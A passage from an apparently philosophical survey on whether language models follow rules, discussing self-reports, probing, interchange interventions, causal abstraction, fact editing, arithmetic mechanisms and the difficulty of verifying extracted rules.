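- The study *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model did better in self-reports that didn't require it to produce a list.
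- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves is largely generic, and that it only weakly tracks how they behave.

The result about ingredients suggests that testers shouldn't rely on asking a model to list its rules. They may learn more by asking it whether it would generalise in a particular kind of case.

### How much a stated rule is worth

A model's statement that it follows a rule is evidence that it does only if the model would be less likely to say so if it didn't follow the rule. Almost any model trained on school mathematics would say that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. If a model would say this 95 per cent of the time whether or not it used that method, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the explanation is no evidence of which method it used.

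Plunkett and colleagues' random numbers make lucky guesses much less likely. A model guessing whether Macbeth likes or dislikes each of the five features would have a 1 in 2⁵ = 32 chance of getting them all right. If a model with self-knowledge would get them all right half the time, five correct answers favour self-knowledge over guessing by a ratio of 0.5/(1/32) = 16.

A model's denial that it generalises from one case is weak evidence. Its training text contains many warnings against hasty generalisation, so it would probably deny the habit either way. An admission would be stronger evidence, provided the question didn't invite it. A tester could check such self-reports by training two copies of the model on examples alone, one to generalise from single vivid members of a group and the other not to. If only the first copy later described itself as generalising from one case, its statement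 would depend on something the training had changed.

Philosophers who tie rules to a shared practice would ask for more than a reliable report. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a system can reliably report its own operations even if its reports aren't commitments, which others can challenge and the system must then justify or revise. On that view, the copy that says it generalises from one case has described a tendency but hasn't shown that it treats the rule as a standard.

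Those who require a common mechanism face a different problem, because a self-report is itself behaviour. Single and Patchwork answer every question alike, including questions about how they reason. Suppose both say that they apply one rule to chess clubs, towns and firms. If this means that a single mechanism produces their answers in all three cases, it is true of Single and false of Patchwork.

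## Evidence from inside the network

An engineer who can inspect and change a model's internals could, in principle, tell Single from Patchwork. She can settle questions this way that she couldn't settle from outputs alone. For example, a tester could distinguish He and colleagues' two matched networks by recording a single unit. But language models have billions of weights, and it is easy to mistake information that is merely present in a network for information the network uses.

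### Information that the network doesn't use

Researchers often use a probe to look for information inside a network. They run the network on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers that its units produce for each input. They then train the probe, a separate, simple classifier, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to look for properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length. They warn that researchers need to be careful when interpreting the presence of information in a network.

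Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a question describes one member of a group or several. The question itself contains that information, so we should expect the activations to carry some trace of it, even if that trace has no effect on the answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, so that it continues "the key next to the counter" with "is" and "the keys next to the counter" with "are". A neuron is added that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the new model produces the same output as the old one for every input. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the extra neuron, even though nothing in the model uses it.

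### Changing one internal state

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses some information. If the network has a causal common factor of Davies's kind, changing that factor should affect every answer that falls under the pattern at once.

Suppose the engineer suppresses some internal state while the model processes the chess club example, and the model no longer calls the members eccentric. She then suppresses the same state while it processes the examples of the tiger in the town and the accountant in prison. Those generalisations should also disappear in Single but remain in Patchwork.

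She also has to check answers that have nothing to do with the rule, because damaging a part that the model needs for every sentence would stop all its generalisations along with everything else. If she has found a common factor for the candidate rule, she should be able to suppress it and leave the model able to add numbers or report the result of a survey.

If nothing changes, she can't conclude that the state was idle. Budding notes that several layers of a network often do similar work, so another layer may have taken over.

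### Swapping one step of a calculation

Suppressing a state can show that the network's behaviour depends on it, but not what the state represents. Researchers can learn more from an interchange intervention, in which they copy a state from one run of the network into another and predict what the network will then do.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that takes two steps. The input consists of four items. The first step is to work out whether the first two match and whether the last two match. The second is to answer "yes" if those two verdicts agree and "no" if they don't. With letters as the items, an interchange intervention looks like this:

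| Run | Items | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B B | yes | yes | yes |
| Source | D E F G | no | no | yes |
| Base, with the first verdict copied from the source | A A B B | no | yes | no |

Both ordinary runs end in "yes". If the network works out the first verdict separately, and the researchers have found the state that carries it, copying that state from the source run into the base run should change the output to "no". Copying a state that carried the final answer instead would leave the output as "yes".

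Causal abstraction generalises this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can map the network's internal states onto the algorithm's steps so that changing a step and changing the corresponding state always have matching effects. In practice, they try many swaps and report the proportion in which the effects match. A verdict may be spread over many neurons, so they usually train a program to find the combination that carries it, then test that combination on swaps not used in training.

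The candidate rule can also be split into two steps: detecting that the question describes one striking member of a group with some feature, and inferring that members generally have it. A tester could take the state that seems to encode the result of the first step in the question about the tiger, and copy it into one about a survey where two of forty chess players kept snakes. If she has found the right state, the model should now estimate that most of the players keep snakes. A mechanism that dealt only with small towns could hardly produce that result.

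### Editing a fact

The best-known early interventions on language models concerned facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. According to Budding, they first disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The important ones were in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of the middle layers.

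Meng and colleagues suggested that an MLP can work like a store that receives a subject and returns what the model has learned about it. They calculated a small change to the weights of one MLP that would make it return "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases, and sometimes to related prompts. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to put the tower in Berlin said that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

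In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the first method had located the fact. So knowing where a fact seems to be stored doesn't tell an engineer where to edit it. An edit can work at a place that isn't the source of the fact, just as a printer can change the football score in a newspaper without being the source of the score.

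The same reasoning weakens the case that these experiments revealed a causal common factor. The experiments show that one edit can change many of the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower. But the model may have used several routes to "Paris" before the edit, and the edit may have overridden them all. To show that the answers already shared a route, researchers would need to remove or swap the original state and find that the answers change together.

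### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

Arithmetic is a better comparison for a rule of reasoning because it applies to cases the model has never seen. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do short calculations such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

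Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others responded whenever the first number was even. Many neurons each slightly raised the probability of the answer, 158, and together they made it the most probable, though no single neuron computed it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

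They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Switching off the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the calculations to which it applied by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other calculations. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a particular calculation did far more damage than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't. When the model got a calculation wrong, slightly more heuristics applied than usual, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker.

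A collection like this could still count as following one rule even though each part is narrow. A child who adds in columns follows a rule, but relies on memorised sums of single digits, which are also narrow. Narrow heuristics can also be combined to find an answer that no single one could determine. If one heuristic limits the answer to between 150 and 159 and another shows that it ends in 8, the answer must be 158. Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 seem to have worked in much this way.

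The child, however, also has a way of carrying that she reuses in every column, so her method works for numbers of any length. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 226,000 − 68,000. Nikankin and colleagues studied only numbers that a model reads as single units, which for Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. They acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

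By Davies's standard, each heuristic could be a common factor for its own small pattern, such as subtractions with results from 150 to 180. Tacit knowledge of subtraction would require something that contributes in the same way to all subtractions, which the knockouts didn't reveal. The model also differs somewhat from Patchwork. If Patchwork lost its mechanism for chess clubs, it would lose all those answers, while Llama3-8B still got most calculations right after losing a heuristic that normally helped with them. Dennett and Schwitzgebel would ask only how reliably the model subtracts, and its answers were good but not perfect.

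### Six months after August

More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something much more like a common factor in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had used probes to show that language models represent the months in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face, so a natural guess was that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle.

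Feucht and colleagues found that the model does ordinary addition without using its circular representation of the months, although that representation is easy to decode. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The model has combined the two numbers by layer 18, but a probe can't reliably find the circle at the position where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25.

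The best evidence comes from interchange interventions between different kinds of question. When the researchers copied the relevant state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and it gave the predicted month about as reliably as it answers normal questions about months. When they copied the state from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers, so the copied state must have contained the total rather than the month. Over 60 per cent of these month-to-sum swaps gave the predicted number, counting the strange answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

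The model uses the same mechanism for questions about weekdays and times of day. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's MLP. Each cluster of these neurons tracks the total in cycles of a certain length. For example, a cycle of 2 separates odd totals from even ones, and a cycle of 10 gives the last digit. Together the neurons produce a total that the model uses for calendars, clocks and plain sums, which is very close to what Davies asked for, although someone who examined them individually might well describe them as narrow heuristics. Some of the swaps failed, so the model may also reach the answer in other ways.

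The swaps also help show whether a wrong answer comes from lacking a rule or from failing to carry it out, which behaviour left open. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When the copied state came from a month question that the model had answered incorrectly, it produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of swaps. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

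### Rules formed from examples in the prompt

When a model works out a rule from examples in a prompt, its weights don't change, so the rule can exist only in its activations. Loo and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's labels for "wudsy" objects and the rules it wrote came from the same representation. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study from Brown University, tested this on a small Llama 3.1 model.

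The model saw a series of labelled objects, labelled a new one and then stated the rule. If a single internal state produced both the label and the stated rule, changing that state should often change both. In a second run, the researchers changed the labels in the examples until the model gave the new object the opposite label. They then copied activations between the two runs, a few at a time. For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", some copies changed the label, but none changed the stated rule.

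In another test, the researchers let the model label the object, then replaced that label with its opposite before the model stated the rule. The stated rule changed about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model was finding a rule to fit the label, though a model might also reasonably treat its own label as one more example to learn from. The result of a third test is harder to justify. When the researchers showed the model a different new object that should have received the same label, the stated rule changed about 80 per cent of the time.

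So the stated rule was probably not the source of this model's labels. But the researchers ran the copying test only once for each rule, and had already found that small models were poor at labelling objects and stating rules in the same reply. Larger Llama models did both well and might have a shared representation that the small one lacks.

The Brown researchers also planned to find out whether a model applies the rule "yellow or a circle, but not both" as a single operation or builds it from "and", "or" and "not", the words GPT-4 mostly used in the rules it wrote for Loo and colleagues. They had no results yet, and the question is hard to answer even for a network with a handful of neurons.

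### Several explanations of one small network

Logicians call "A or B, but not both" exclusive or (XOR). There are several ways to work it out in two steps. One is to check that at least one of A and B is true, and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B without A.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every explanation that passed the usual tests. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each part, they could match the neurons to logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for them in the network with interchange interventions. Both algorithms got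 perfect scores, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

Quine's problem of equivalent grammars therefore also arises inside the network. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms already showed that researchers who can see every weight may disagree about which algorithm a network uses. Here, a single team found incompatible answers that its tests couldn't tell apart.

XOR is a particularly unfavourable case because its two yes/no inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few chances for one explanation to fail where another succeeds. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer possible explanations, but larger networks had many more. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working parts in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody has shown whether large language models have the same problem.

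Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. That could satisfy an engineer who wants to stop a model generalising from one case. But if two different rules pass every causal test equally well, it is less satisfying for anyone who thinks that following a rule means acting because of that particular rule.

### A mapping that does the work itself

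The mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's steps raises a further problem. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. Most of the proof's assumptions are mild. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some pattern of activations would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the network itself doesn't have to carry out the algorithm's reasoning.

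The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't perform the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by the words "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues took untrained models with random weights and found mappings under which every swap had the result that a sensible algorithm for the task predicted.

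They also found that when they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it with different names, most of the swaps failed. A tester looking for the candidate rule could use the same check by training the mapping on questions about clubs and testing it on towns and firms.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only simple mappings, in which each step of the algorithm corresponds to a direction in activation space. With these mappings, random networks no longer passed, and the scores rose as the model learned the task. But the extra neuron for gender shows that even a simple mapping can mislead. Suppose one direction has the value −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the unused neuron has the value −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones. "The man" then gives (−1, −2) and "the woman" gives (−1, 2).

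A mapping can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single feature. Copying the woman's position along the diagonal into the man's run adds 2 to both numbers, so (−1, −2) becomes (1, 0). The first number now encodes "plural", and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". In normal use the first number is −1 for both the man and the woman, so the swap wrongly suggests that the subject's gender controls the verb.

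Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. In 2026 they found examples in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Parasite features are less likely to explain Feucht and colleagues' results, because they located the relevant states separately for each kind of question and then swapped those states between kinds. They also trained probes only on plain sums and used them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to make the changes ten times larger. A parasite feature fitted to one task would be unlikely to work so well on others.

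### Comparing networks without stating the rule

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to find out whether two networks work alike without first explaining how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, so each variant should work the same way as its original. They then check repeatedly whether a network's internal activity is more like its own variant's or the other network's. If the two networks work alike, each outcome should occur about equally often.

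Their score is 1 if half of the comparisons favour the network's own variant and 0 if all of them do, so 190 out of 200 gives a score of 0.1. They tried the method on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All of them were right more than 96 per cent of the time, but some sorted the list and others counted. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks, which used four slightly different procedures, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with what other researchers had found by examining the models' internal workings.

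Sun and Toneva also compared a single model's activity on two tasks. A tester could do the same with questions about chess clubs and about towns. A low score would be evidence that the model handles them differently. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from one mechanism or from two that work the same way, and Davies's conditions require a single mechanism. The method also depends on knowing which parts of a network play no role. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working parts, which suggests that researchers could disagree about that too.

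### Checking a rule on every input

Suppose the engineer extracts a rule from a network and wants to be certain that it has no exceptions. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard this is for rules stating that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. The builder rule is an example, and with only three yes/no inputs she could try all eight combinations. With 300 yes/no inputs there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

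An investigator who can see a network's weights could try to reason about the network instead of testing every input. Wurm proved that, for common kinds of network, deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. The investigator can quickly confirm an exception if given one. But a method that could always quickly establish that there are no exceptions would also solve a wide range of other problems that computer scientists believe have no quick general solution.

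Wurm's proof turns any logic puzzle of a certain standard type into a network whose output reaches 1 for some input if the puzzle has a solution, and always stays below 1 if it doesn't. Checking the rule "the output is always below 1" is then the same as showing that the puzzle can't be solved. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Determining whether a set of extracted rules is consistent, or whether it settles the output for every input, is at least as hard as checking a rule.

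The engineer would have trouble setting up the calculation for the candidate rule. Wurm's conditions are precise statements about the network's numerical inputs, such as "the first input is between 1 and 2", and nobody has a formula of that kind for "the question describes one striking member of a group". She could train a second network to recognise such questions, but she would then have to find out what rule that network follows.
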